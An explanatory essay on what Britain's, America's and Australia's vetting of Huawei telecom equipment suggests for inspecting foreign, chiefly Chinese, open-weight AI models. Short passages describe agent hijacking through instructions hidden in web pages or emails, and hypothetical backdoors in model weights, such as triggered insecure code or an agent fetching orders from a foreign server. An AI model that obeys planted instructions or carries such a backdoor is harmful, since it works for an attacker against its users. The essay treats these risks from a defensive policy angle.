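# What the vetting of foreign telecom equipment teaches about vetting foreign AI models

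## Telecom equipment, AI weights and the reasons for vetting them

Governments vet foreign technology when it will do work that their country cannot easily go without. Vetting covers any check that a government or a large buyer makes before relying on a product, such as reading its code, testing it, or asking who owns the supplier and which state can give it orders. For most of the past two decades, the best-known case was telecom equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The newer case is AI models trained in China, which companies elsewhere download and build into their own products.

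### What an operator gets from its supplier

A mobile network has two main parts. The radio access network consists of the masts, antennas and base stations that exchange signals with phones. The core is a much smaller set of computers that checks who a subscriber is, routes calls and data, and keeps the billing records. Network operators buy most of this equipment from a handful of suppliers, chiefly Huawei and ZTE of China, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland.

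Software controls most of what this equipment does. The supplier's engineers write source code, which other programmers can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. The operator normally receives only the binary, which is very hard for people to read. The sale also starts a relationship of ten years or more. The supplier sends updates that fix faults and add features, and its engineers often log in remotely to diagnose failures. New equipment has to work with what is already on the mast, which favours the existing supplier. Switching suppliers is also expensive. The US Congress funded a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" Huawei and ZTE equipment, and the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and a second House committee expect the same to happen with AI.

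### How an AI model is made and used

A large language model begins as a huge set of more or less random numbers. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one), and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of tokens, these numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions, refuse some of them and use tools. GLM-5, which the Chinese developer Zhipu released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

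Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, so they have no source code like a base station's. The nearest equivalent is the training data and the training recipe, and most users never see either. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund et al., 2025) found that models with disclosed training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

A developer can offer the finished model in two ways. It can host the model on its own servers and let customers send text and receive answers over an application programming interface (API). Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model. Anyone can then download the file, load it into inference software, usually written by somebody else, and run the model without the developer. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples and so changing the weights. Webster (2026)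 notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. Many companies therefore rent a copy from a hosting firm, often one in their own country, instead of running the model on their own computers.

Foreign models also reach users under other names. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from China's Moonshot AI, and that this became public only after an independent developer recognised the base.

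A model by itself only produces text. In an agentic deployment, the surrounding software treats some of that text as commands (open this file, run this query, change this setting), carries them out and feeds the results back to the model for the next step. A fault that would give a chatbot's user a bad answer can therefore cause an agent to change a firewall rule.

### Three risks that debates confuse

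*Accidental flaws* are mistakes the maker did not intend and that any attacker can exploit. In telecom equipment, a typical example is code that mishandles memory and lets an outsider crash the device or take it over. In AI, a common one is vulnerability to agent hijacking, where instructions hidden in a web page or an email make an agent work for whoever wrote them. CNAS cites a US government test in which agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. This weakness is serious, but criminals in any country can exploit it, and the test result is not evidence that anyone planted it.

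*Planted behaviour* is deliberate. A backdoor is behaviour that the maker has hidden in a product and that appears only under a condition the maker knows, called the trigger. For example, a base station might accept an undocumented password, or a model might write sound code until a request mentions a particular organisation. It can be hard to tell a backdoor from an accident. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's summary of the House committees' findings, mentions that independent researchers got less secure code from some Chinese models when the prompt touched on politically sensitive topics. This looks like a trigger, but it could equally be a side effect of the political training that Chinese developers build into their models, and the output alone is not enough to tell which.

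*Later control* is what the supplier, or a government with power over the supplier, can do after the sale. A product can pass every test on the day of inspection and still carry this risk, which comes from the next update, the maintenance login or the customer's inability to switch suppliers. The risk is not limited to Chinese products. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, mentions a brief ban in the summer of 2026 on overseas access to Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Customers abroad lost access to a hosted model because of a decision in Washington.

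| | Telecom equipment | Foreign model hosted by its developer | Downloaded weights on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental flaws | Applies; the supplier issues fixes | Applies; the developer can fix every customer's copy at once | Applies; the user must add protections, retrain or switch to a newer release |
| Planted behaviour | Applies, in hardware, in software or in a later update | Applies; the developer can add it at any time, even for a single customer | Applies if it was in the weights at download or entered through someone else's fine-tuning |
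| Later control | Applies, through updates, remote maintenance and spare parts | Applies most strongly; the developer sees the data and can alter or withdraw the model | No direct channel; dependence on future releases remains |

The comparison with Huawei is weakest in the bottom right-hand cell. A file of weights does not connect to its developer. According to IANS, the House committees themselves accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A downloaded copy also keeps working if the developer changes its terms, but the user may not get the next version. Webster argues that the Chinese government can certainly stop companies from publishing weights, and in July 2026 Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions that would cover open-weight models, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.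 Companies can also decide to stop on their own. The Chinese technology group Alibaba offered the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through its API, then went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8 while asking outside hosting firms for a share of revenue.

The harm from that loss would depend on how hard it is to switch. The American delivery company DoorDash told the House committees that it could replace Chinese models in most of its uses almost immediately, but that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Both are far quicker than rebuilding a phone network.

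Two things make downloaded AI weights more like telecom equipment. First, each new release is a new product, and an inspector's findings about the old one do not automatically apply to it. Second, an agent may have internet access. If someone had planted a backdoor in its weights that made it fetch new instructions from a server abroad, they could control the agent even after the user had downloaded it.

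### Evaluation, assurance and certification

People use the words evaluation, assurance and certification loosely, and much of the disagreement about vetting comes from mistaking one for another. Evaluation means examining and testing a product and recording the results. Assurance is a stated degree of confidence that a risk is under control. It rests on evaluations and other evidence, such as how carefully the maker works, and is a weaker claim than a finding that the product is safe. Certification is a formal statement that a named product met named requirements in named tests.

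Vetting a ladder can involve evaluation, assurance and certification. In an evaluation, a laboratory hangs 150 kilograms from the middle rung and records how far the rails bend. For assurance, a building firm's safety officer reads the result, visits the factory, inspects the firm's own ladders every month and tells the directors that she is fairly confident none will fail under a worker this year. She may withdraw that assurance next year if the maker has grown careless, even if the firm still has the same ladders. In certification, a standards body issues a document stating that this model of ladder, as the maker submitted it, met the strength requirement in a published standard. The certificate does not cover a ladder standing on ice or one that somebody has since shortened.

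The British centre that evaluated Huawei's products from 2010 existed to provide assurance about them. With AI models, users ordinarily alter the product after it has been vetted, since fine-tuning is much of the reason for downloading weights.

### How widely companies outside China use these models

Chinese open-weight models are now the most popular in the world by nearly every public count, although the counts measure different things and none measures use directly.

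Downloads are the broadest measure of adoption. Hugging Face (2026), the main public library of open models, reported that Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads in the year to March 2026, the largest share of any country. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. It also found that 70% of new derivatives published in February 2026 were based on Chinese models.

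These numbers can err in either direction. Automated software tests inflate the count by downloading the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers with it adds only one download. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but find that the usage data they have follow the same trend. Totals also differ between sources. Lambert and Brand count 942 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family from late 2023 to March 2026; by August, Rai was reporting more than 3 billion for Alibaba's open models in six months. Growth may explain part of the difference, and a wider definition of the family may explain another part. Counts by the developer's country also do not separate users in China from users elsewhere.

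Traffic is a closer measure of use. OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to many competing models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. In the week to 22 November 2026 it carried 210 trillion tokens, of which the six Chinese models in its top nine handled 111 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026). Chinese models therefore had at least 53% of the traffic. For American companies alone, estimates of the Chinese share in July 2026 range from the 58% in a Fortune (2026) commentary to the 63% quoted in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, up from less than 10% a year earlier. But OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around, and its figures leave out firms that contract directly with OpenAI or Anthropic.

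Measured by spending, however, Chinese open models have only a small share of the American market. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, commissioned a survey of 400 American corporate decision-makers in September 2026. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, says that 89% of their spending on open models went to Chinese ones. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) reports the same figure, but adds that open models made up only 4% of American companies' spending on models. Together, the two figures imply that Chinese open models received less than 4% of the total. Fortune (2026) reported a similarly low figure for open models from the payments company Ramp. Among Ramp's customers that buy AI, 6.1% paid for a platform serving open models in July, up from 4.5% in January.

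Spending understates use, however. Open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.70 for closed ones, according to 观察者网. A company that runs downloaded weights pays the developer nothing. Chinese open-weight models probably account for a substantial minority of American companies' AI work but only a small part of their AI spending. Any more exact estimate would be a guess. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) asked policymakers to base their decisions on a detailed understanding of real-world deployment, but that understanding still does not exist.

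The kinds of work these models do are somewhat clearer, at least at the companies that have described them. Companies usually choose the models for their price. The founder of Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, said in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that it moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek-V4 because the model was about ten times cheaper. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers, who use them for routine jobs such as code review and summarising documents. The rental platform Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Much of the download total comes from far smaller models, which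 people use for search, tagging and document processing.

Agents already account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to 观察者网, so much of this traffic involves models that take actions. Interest in a typical open model lasts only about six weeks, by Hugging Face's figures, which is less time than a thorough inspection of a telecom product would take. None of the counts separates out use in power grids, hospitals or phone networks, where governments worry most.

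### Where the positions part

Governments and their advisers have taken three positions on foreign suppliers. Some would inspect the product and manage the remaining risk, some would exclude suppliers from countries they distrust, and some would hold every supplier to the same standards. They disagree about how much an inspection can find, whether the product in use is the one the inspectors saw, who can keep an evaluator independent, and whether limits on where and how a product runs can make up for an untrusted supplier.

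## The case for inspecting and managing: the British evaluation centre

The British officials who chose to inspect Huawei's equipment distrusted the company. Ian Levy, then technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in January 2020 that the authorities had always treated Huawei as a high-risk vendor, according to the Express & Star's *Huawei risk can be mitigated, cyber security experts say* (2020). The NCSC uses the term for suppliers whose characteristics, which can include poor engineering, increase the risk to the country. Levy told the BBC that Huawei's engineering was "very, very shoddy", according to Silicon UK's *NCSC Expert Calls Huawei Security ‘Very, Very Shoddy’*. He and his colleagues still thought Britain could use the equipment, as long as it knew the equipment well and limited the damage any part could do.

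### Why officials preferred inspection to a ban

Their argument starts from the fact that all network equipment has flaws. Telecom equipment software has more than a million lines of code. GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs, told a parliamentary committee in 2008 that nobody could review that much code and be "absolutely confident you have found everything", according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). GCHQ also pointed out that researchers regularly find flaws in every manufacturer's products. An attacker can use a mistake in Swedish or American equipment as readily as one in Chinese equipment, so an operator needs a network that can withstand a compromised component whoever made it. The Cabinet Office gave the evaluation centre the correspondingly modest aim of reducing the risk of using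 Huawei equipment to about that of using equipment from established manufacturers, including the large American ones.

Ciaran Martin, then chief executive of the NCSC, argued in Brussels in February 2019 that a supplier's nationality explained little about how attacks happen. The NCSC had by then managed about 1,200 significant incidents, and he saw no pattern in which the supplier's country of origin was among the main causes for concern (Tech Monitor, 2019). Russia had attacked British networks that, as far as the NCSC knew, contained no Russian equipment.

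This is good evidence that banning Huawei would not have prevented most attacks on Britain up to 2019, but it is much weaker evidence about planted behaviour. The government's Joint Intelligence Committee had warned that if a hostile actor exploited Huawei's position in the network, the attack "would be very difficult to detect or prevent", so Martin's count might have missed such an attack. A state saving its access for a war would also have left no incidents to count in peacetime.

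Officials still considered nationality. The NCSC (2020) published six criteria for identifying a high-risk vendor, and only one covers foreign influence. The others are the vendor's scale in Britain, its scale elsewhere, the quality and openness of its engineering, its past behaviour and its ability to keep supplying. Huawei met several of the criteria because it had a large share of the British market, its engineering was poor, American sanctions threatened its supplies, and the Chinese government could order it to act against Britain under China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. The NCSC told operators not to assume that every high-risk vendor was Chinese.

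Inspection can expose bad engineering and push a supplier to improve, but it cannot change the laws the supplier must obey. To limit the risk from those laws, the NCSC advised operators in January 2020 to keep high-risk vendors out of the network core and to give them at most 35% of the newer access networks.

They also worried about what a ban would do to the market. Martin argued that an excessively dominant company has little incentive to take security seriously and becomes a prime target for the most capable attackers, as Computer Weekly reported. The Intelligence and Security Committee, otherwise a critic of the British arrangement, wrote in 2013 that probably only Huawei and Ericsson could build a complete 4G network from their own equipment, and that any supplier would almost certainly make or buy parts in China. It considered a ban on all Chinese companies impractical and unlikely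 to provide the security that supporters of a ban expected. Martin's argument about dominance also counts against buying too much from Huawei. The NCSC thought it realistic that, without government intervention, Britain would become nationally dependent on the company within three years.

The last argument for inspection, and the one officials seem to have valued most, is that it produced knowledge. Martin said that 15 years of dealing with Huawei had given Britain "a wealth of understanding of the company", according to the South China Morning Post. When inspections went badly and the official level of confidence fell in 2018, he said the regime was "proving its worth", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Boss* reported. The argument has some merit, because Britain already had a great many Huawei base stations installed, and a ban would not have told operators which ones had which faults. The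 knowledge is much less useful to a country that never bought the equipment.

Counting bad results as a success for the inspectors is also risky, because good results would count as one too, and then no result could count against them. But in July 2020 the NCSC showed what would make officials give up. New American sanctions were about to force Huawei to redesign its products with tools that were "totally unknown to us", and the NCSC expected inspection to become much harder and perhaps impossible. It told operators not to buy the redesigned 5G equipment, because its case for managing the risk had always depended on inspectors being able to understand the product.

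### From BT's upgrade to the 2010 agreement

Inspection began in response to a purchase, and ministers did not know about the security concerns it raised. In 2003 BT, which runs much of Britain's telecom infrastructure, invited bids for a £10 billion upgrade and told officials that Huawei was interested. Officials set up a working group, which initially concluded that the government had no legal means of blocking the contract. The Cabinet Office later acknowledged that the Telecommunications Act 1984 provided one. But officials feared trade and diplomatic consequences, and a compensation claim from BT for hundreds of millions of pounds. In 2004 the government's Intelligence and Security Co-ordinator told BT in a letter that it would have to make its own commercial decision.

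A government advisory body recommended in March 2005 that operators avoid equipment from untrusted suppliers. BT gave Huawei a contract that December. The Home Secretary learned of the security concerns in January 2006, and only because officials wanted approval to help BT check the equipment.

BT began installing Huawei's equipment in January 2007. BT had set up its own security teams to work with GCHQ, and in 2008 GCHQ's information security arm helped it confirm that the network's design would protect it. Other operators then started buying from Huawei without the same protections. In February 2010 the government took its concerns to Huawei's British subsidiary and proposed a dedicated centre, which GCHQ later described as a way to "scale that protection to other providers". Huawei agreed in writing, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened that November in Banbury,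 Oxfordshire. Early documents call it "the Cell".

Huawei owned and fully funded the centre and employed its staff, who were British nationals with government security clearance. The Intelligence and Security Committee thought Huawei had a strong commercial reason to co-operate, because a good record in Britain would help it win over other governments.

The centre's task was narrower at first than it later became. GCHQ's specialists thought that anyone hiding malicious code would most likely put it in an update, so the centre was to assess upgrades before operators installed them and take only random samples of new products. Even this work was slow to start, because Huawei's headquarters was reluctant to let the code for its products leave China together with its platform code, the common software on which the products run. The centre downloaded the first platform code in March 2012, 16 months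 after it opened. Using the centre was also voluntary, and in 2013 only three of the five British operators with Huawei equipment used it.

GCHQ always meant inspection to work alongside network designs that limited what Huawei's equipment could reach, GCHQ's own technical work to validate the centre's findings, and contracts between the operators and Huawei, which GCHQ called "the most fragile part" of the strategy. The committee thought the centre would be ineffective without these other measures.

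### What the Oversight Board added in 2014

The committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and the government asked its National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, to review the centre. In *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), Darroch concluded that the staff should stay on Huawei's payroll, because employees had full access to code, equipment and design teams, while outsiders would have been restricted by Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers. But he wanted GCHQ to lead in appointing senior staff, and he recommended a board to oversee the centre.

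Martin, then GCHQ's head of cyber security, chaired the Oversight Board when it first met in 2014. Its deputy chairman was Ryan Ding, an executive director of Huawei, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). Two other members came from Huawei, one of them the centre's managing director. Most of the rest were government officials, and BT and Vodafone supplied one executive each.

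The board met quarterly and left the daily work to the centre. Each year it received GCHQ's review of the centre's technical competence, commissioned an outside audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, and told the National Security Adviser how confident it was that the risks were under control. The adviser used the board's judgement to reassure ministers and Parliament. In the first section's terms, the centre carried out evaluations and the board turned them into assurance. Before 2014 the public had little to rely on beyond statements from GCHQ and Huawei, but from 2015 it could read the board's reasons. The board repeatedly decided that it did not need to add a confidential annex.

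The board also gave the centre the objective of helping Huawei's research and development teams make better products, which is unusual for an inspector. In 2014 the centre sent those teams in China more than 100 reports about code quality and practices of concern. GCHQ considered this essential in the long run, since a supplier that keeps making the same mistakes will keep producing new flaws for inspectors to find.

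### One evaluation, step by step

Each year the operators, the NCSC and the centre agreed on a programme of what the centre would examine. They set it jointly partly so that no single operator's commercial deadlines could dominate the schedule, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). An NCSC technical director then approved the programme on the board's behalf, and the centre could change it during the year if the NCSC and the operators concerned agreed. The board knew the programme had been approved but did not normally see the details, because its members from BT and Vodafone would have learned from a list of products awaiting inspection what their competitors planned to launch.

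**Ranking the products.** The centre could not examine every product equally closely, so in 2015 it and GCHQ worked with the operators to rank them. For each type of equipment, they estimated how much harm a vulnerability could do, given how widely operators had installed the equipment and how sensitive its data was. They also estimated how likely an attacker was to exploit it, which depended mainly on how easily the attacker could reach the equipment or its traffic. Finally, they considered the supplier's market share and any protections already in place. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) gives the fullest account of the ranking.

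Nothing in the method was specific to Huawei, so the same scheme could have ranked Nokia's products. It rated the radio access network as high risk, although many people regard that network as the less sensitive half of a mobile network. The centre allocated its effort according to these ratings.

**Receiving the code and equipment.** Huawei delivered source code for its products and platforms. The packages held far more code than any finished product used, so the centre built software to pick out the relevant code. In 2017 Huawei had to deliver everything again because its headquarters had been sending only a subset of the code in its repositories. The new packages all contained more code. The centre also assembled Huawei's equipment into working copies of the operators' networks, and after moving to larger premises it could test several at once.

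**Evaluating a single product.** In a product evaluation, analysts generally tested one product without knowing how an operator would use it. They used these evaluations mainly for minor updates to products they had already examined and for low-risk equipment that attackers could not easily reach. The work was fairly mechanical. Software tools sent malformed messages to the product's external connections to see whether it would fail, checked its settings against the security baseline Huawei had declared, and scanned some of the source code for known kinds of mistake. The analysts also ran tools they had written for Huawei's technology. In the early trials, they found some of the flaws with publicly available vulnerability scanners.

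**Evaluating a whole deployment.** A solution evaluation was more like a planned attack. The centre reproduced the part of an operator's network where the products would run, using the operator's real configuration where possible. Analysts and the operator worked out how the parts depended on one another. The analysts then listed areas to examine, based on flaws they had already reported, including those in other products with the same code, and on Huawei's claims to have fixed them. They revised the list as they learned more.

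For example, a base station might pass every test on its own and still be dangerous in a network where an office computer can reach its maintenance connection. Only the second kind of evaluation would be likely to catch that. These evaluations were slow, and from 2012 the centre planned only four a year.

In both kinds of evaluation, the analysts depended on automated tools. Some mapped the routes a program can take through its instructions, which helped the analysts find subtler mistakes than a reader would notice. Others searched many products at once for the same weakness. The centre was also trying to prove that the software running in British networks came from the source code its analysts had read, which turned out to be one of its hardest jobs.

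From 2012 the centre reported each flaw, once assessed, to three parties at the same time. The NCSC judged the national risk, the affected operators used the finding in their own risk management, and Huawei's headquarters worked on a repair. Huawei therefore could not keep a finding from the affected operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes one exception. If a flaw was of national significance, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while the British side assessed the danger and protected itself. This happened in 2019, when the centre's analysts, who all worked for Huawei, temporarily withheld the full details of a flaw from the company.

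**Following up.** A security response team in Shenzhen warned other British operators that might have the same problem, and the centre tracked the repairs across product versions. The centre also tested whether a repair had worked when the board or the NCSC asked it to. It produced eight of these broader reports in 2019, some on the general quality of Huawei's software.

The centre could tell an operator that a product was bad, but the operator decided whether to use it. One operator installed a new Huawei system for handling text messages despite problems the centre had found in it. The operator expected to move to a later version that the centre would evaluate, but had not done so by mid-2018.

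### A small staff and a long list of products

The centre had 18 staff in April 2012, 30 by the spring of 2016 and 39 at the end of 2019. It still had 39 a year later, when its budget covered 40 staff and two spare posts, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

All staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold. The process typically took six months, which slowed hiring, and new recruits worked under escort in the meantime. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications, held 29 face-to-face interviews and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one withdrew before starting. In 2017 three people who had already begun work failed the vetting and had to leave.

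| Year | Product evaluations completed | Solution evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | 4 |
| 2015 | 10 | 4 |
| 2017 | 27 | 3 |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 |

Nearly all the growth was in product evaluations, where automation helps most. The number of solution evaluations barely changed, although the staff had roughly doubled since 2013. The pandemic caused the fall in 2020.

The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant product in Britain at least once every two years, and in 2019 the centre was meeting that goal. At that year's rate it could complete 84 product evaluations in two years. But a product could change considerably between evaluations, and operators often ran different versions of it. In 2019 four operators had five versions of the same 5G base station among them, and the analysts had to examine each one.

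About 40 people could keep a regular watch on one supplier's products in one medium-sized country and closely examine four or five deployments a year. The British government did not pay for this work. But most of what was in the networks received only the more mechanical kind of check.

### The same idea applied to foreign AI models

Applying this position to AI would mean setting up a permanent centre, supervised by government, to inspect foreign weights before anyone uses them in a critical service. The centre would accept that companies will use Chinese models, as Britain accepted that BT would use Huawei equipment, and would try to understand those models better than any single user could.

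Inspectors could download an AI model's open weights on the day of release, whereas the Banbury centre waited 16 months for platform code. But weights are not source code, and how much inspectors can learn from them is a harder question than any the British faced with base stations. Inspectors would still have to ask the developer for the training data and recipe.

The British ranking method could be applied to AI models almost unchanged. A centre could rank models by how many critical services use them, what information they handle and how easily an attacker can feed them text. A model that sorts a hospital's incoming email might rank above a more capable one that summarises the hospital's old meeting minutes. As in the British method, the ranking would not depend on who made the model.

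The distinction between products and solutions may be even more useful for AI than it was for telecoms. Testing a model by itself is easy to do and to automate. But in an agentic deployment, the danger depends on which tools the model can use and what they are allowed to change. For the equivalent of a solution evaluation, the centre would copy a power company's system, with the same fine-tuned model, instructions and permissions, and specialists would then try to hijack the agent or provoke it into harmful actions. Based on the British record, a centre of 40 people would probably complete only a handful of these evaluations a year, though AI tools could now do much of the analysts' work.

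Speed would be a serious problem. The British aimed to inspect each product every two years, but interest in a typical open model lasts about six weeks. A centre could keep up only if critical services stayed on a few approved models much longer than other customers. Power companies and hospitals might accept that, since they are used to running old software. Somebody would also have to find out which models they use, because a developer that publishes weights, unlike Huawei, often doesn't know who its customers are.

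Funding inspections and getting flaws fixed would be harder still. Huawei paid for the centre and fixed many of the flaws found there because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain and impress other governments. A developer that earns nothing directly from downloads has less reason to fund an inspector or respond to its findings. Some developers might co-operate for their reputation, or because they also sell hosted versions of their models. Otherwise the government or users would have to pay for the inspections, and users would have to fix the flaws themselves.

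## The case for exclusion

Supporters of exclusion argue that the main risk lies in the supplier's relationship with its government, which inspecting the product cannot reveal. Even if the Banbury centre had correctly reported that a Huawei base station's software was perfect, the report would have been little help if the Chinese state had ordered the company to tamper with it a year later.

The case for excluding a supplier requires three things to be true: a foreign state can compel the supplier to follow its orders, the supplier can carry them out after the sale, and the buyer is unlikely to notice and stop the supplier in time. British officials disagreed with American and Australian officials mainly about how much a buyer could notice and stop.

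### The American warning of 2012

The U.S. House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence set out the case for exclusion in its October 2012 *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues Posed by Chinese Telecommunications Companies Huawei and ZTE*. Huawei had invited an inquiry in an open letter the year before. The committee questioned executives of both companies and asked for documents about their ownership, state funding and internal Communist Party committees. It found the answers evasive and incomplete, and concluded that it could not trust either company to be free of foreign state influence. It recommended that the government keep their equipment and components out of sensitive systems and urged private operators to buy from other suppliers.

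The committee was mainly concerned with who could influence the companies, so a clean test result would not have changed its mind. It did not search the equipment for flaws, and its public report does not describe a backdoor.

Huawei and ZTE had offered to let private American security firms test their products, an arrangement similar to the Banbury centre but with no role for the government. The committee had several objections. A laboratory normally tests one version of a product in one configuration, but network equipment behaves differently depending on how an operator configures, installs and maintains it. Manufacturers change their products faster than anyone can thoroughly evaluate them, and tests before installation do not cover the years of updates and repairs afterwards. A laboratory that the supplier pays has a conflict of interest. The committee also thought that finding every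 serious mistake in a complex product was an enormous job, and that finding flaws a clever insider had hidden on purpose was virtually impossible.

It warned that evaluation could even give buyers a "false sense of security". A weak evaluation would be worse than none if an operator skipped its own study of the risks to its network because an accredited expert had approved the equipment.

British experience supports this warning only in part. Officials publicly reported less confidence as the centre learned more, so they at least did not mistake inspection for approval. But the committee was judging a scheme without GCHQ's backing, and its warning seems right when a supplier hires the laboratory and a busy customer never questions the results. The points about configuration and updates apply to any evaluator, including a government one.

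### How Australian officials tested the idea

Simeon Gilding worked at the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of GCHQ, on a team that tried to make it safe to use 5G equipment from any supplier. According to his account in The Strategist's *Editors’ picks for 2020* (2020), the team wrote pages of security measures and checked whether they would stop a capable state working through its own national supplier, "but we failed."

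The team also considered what Australia's agencies could do, and whether anyone could stop them, if Australia had powers like those in China's National Intelligence Law and could direct a company that supplied 5G equipment abroad. It concluded that the agencies would be extremely effective and that nobody would know. If somebody did find out, Australia could plausibly deny it, and the target would already have spent billions of dollars on the equipment.

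Gilding argues that getting into a network is usually the hardest part of hacking, because an attacker has to find flaws that are often specific to one piece of equipment and then chain several together. A supplier's engineers already have access because they maintain the network, so a state that can direct the supplier can skip that step. Code review offers little protection, in his view, because the supplier can send an update after the review. He also doubts that even security-cleared staff would spot malicious code from a first-rate intelligence agency, especially during an outage with customers demanding their service back.

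The Australians also disagreed with the British about 5G. Older networks kept the sensitive functions in a core that was physically and logically separate from the radio equipment at the edge, and Britain planned to keep high-risk vendors out of that core. In 5G, those functions run as software in a cloud, and operators can move some of them closer to customers to reduce delays. The Australian Government's *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers* (2018) therefore predicted that the distinction between core and edge would disappear over time. Witnesses had told the British Parliament that the distinction would survive in Britain because geography made its networks different. Gilding answered that geography was irrelevant, and that an operator could keep core and edge separate only by giving up much of the speed and savings that 5G promised.

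Gilding was more worried about outages than about stolen data. Encryption can protect data, at least in theory, but whoever has access to the radio network can control whether it works. This argument does not depend on how 5G develops. But it poses a problem for the Australian position, because he acknowledged that 4G networks already carried the same risk, and the 2018 decision covered only 5G.

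The Australian government announced that decision on 23 August 2018, having found "no combination of technical security controls that sufficiently mitigate the risks". It told operators that they might fail to protect their networks adequately if a foreign government was likely to give their vendors "extrajudicial directions" (orders made without going through a court) that conflicted with Australian law. A law taking effect that September required operators to protect their networks and let ministers intervene when nothing else would address a serious concern. The guidance did not name any company or country, but Huawei announced that the government had banned it and ZTE from supplying 5G technology (Engadget, 2018).

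The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), which now issues the government's guidance, says Australia's position has not changed since. CISC (2025) still lists no vendors or countries, and it concedes that some exposure to foreign directions may be unavoidable because so few companies make certain components. But the government now says that no combination of controls will "completely" mitigate the risks, where in 2018 it said "sufficiently". The new claim is easier to defend but is a weaker reason for a ban, since hardly any security measure removes a risk completely.

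*5G and National Security*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, observed that under such rules governments assess a foreign state's control over its vendors instead of the vendors themselves. It compared this to the distrust of American online services after the 2013 revelations about the US National Security Agency. Washington can direct American suppliers too, as its brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 showed. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the company could not check every user's nationality in real time and disabled the model for all its customers.

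Gilding answers that a state's power over a supplier is dangerous when the state also has hostile intent, and he cites China's record of hacking foreign networks. Countries can reasonably treat an ally's power over its companies as a smaller risk than an adversary's. But this makes exclusion a political judgement about governments, which laboratory tests cannot confirm or refute.

Exclusion also costs money. In work commissioned by Huawei, Oxford Economics estimated that excluding the company from Australia's 5G networks would reduce GDP by up to A$12 billion by 2035. Gilding thought any serious estimate should also count the cost of security measures, the chance that prices would rise once Huawei had driven out its competitors, and the risk that American action against Huawei would disrupt networks using its equipment. Such action led Britain to reverse its policy on Huawei within six months.

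### Why Britain changed course in July 2020

In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply a capped share of its newer access networks. Huawei designed many of its own chips with American software, and foreign factories, chiefly TSMC's in Taiwan, made them with American machinery. On 15 May the US Commerce Department changed its export rules so that these factories would need an American licence to make chips to Huawei's designs. Huawei would have to find different chips and design tools for its future products.

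The NCSC advised that it could no longer give sufficient assurance about the future 5G products that the rule affected. On 14 July Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for telecoms, told the House of Commons that operators would have to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

None of this followed from the discovery of a backdoor. The government left Huawei's 2G, 3G and 4G equipment in place because the American rule affected only future products and its advisers saw no security reason to remove the older ones. That decision would have been strange if inspectors had caught Huawei sabotaging its equipment. The inspectors had lost the ability to understand the product, which inspection requires.

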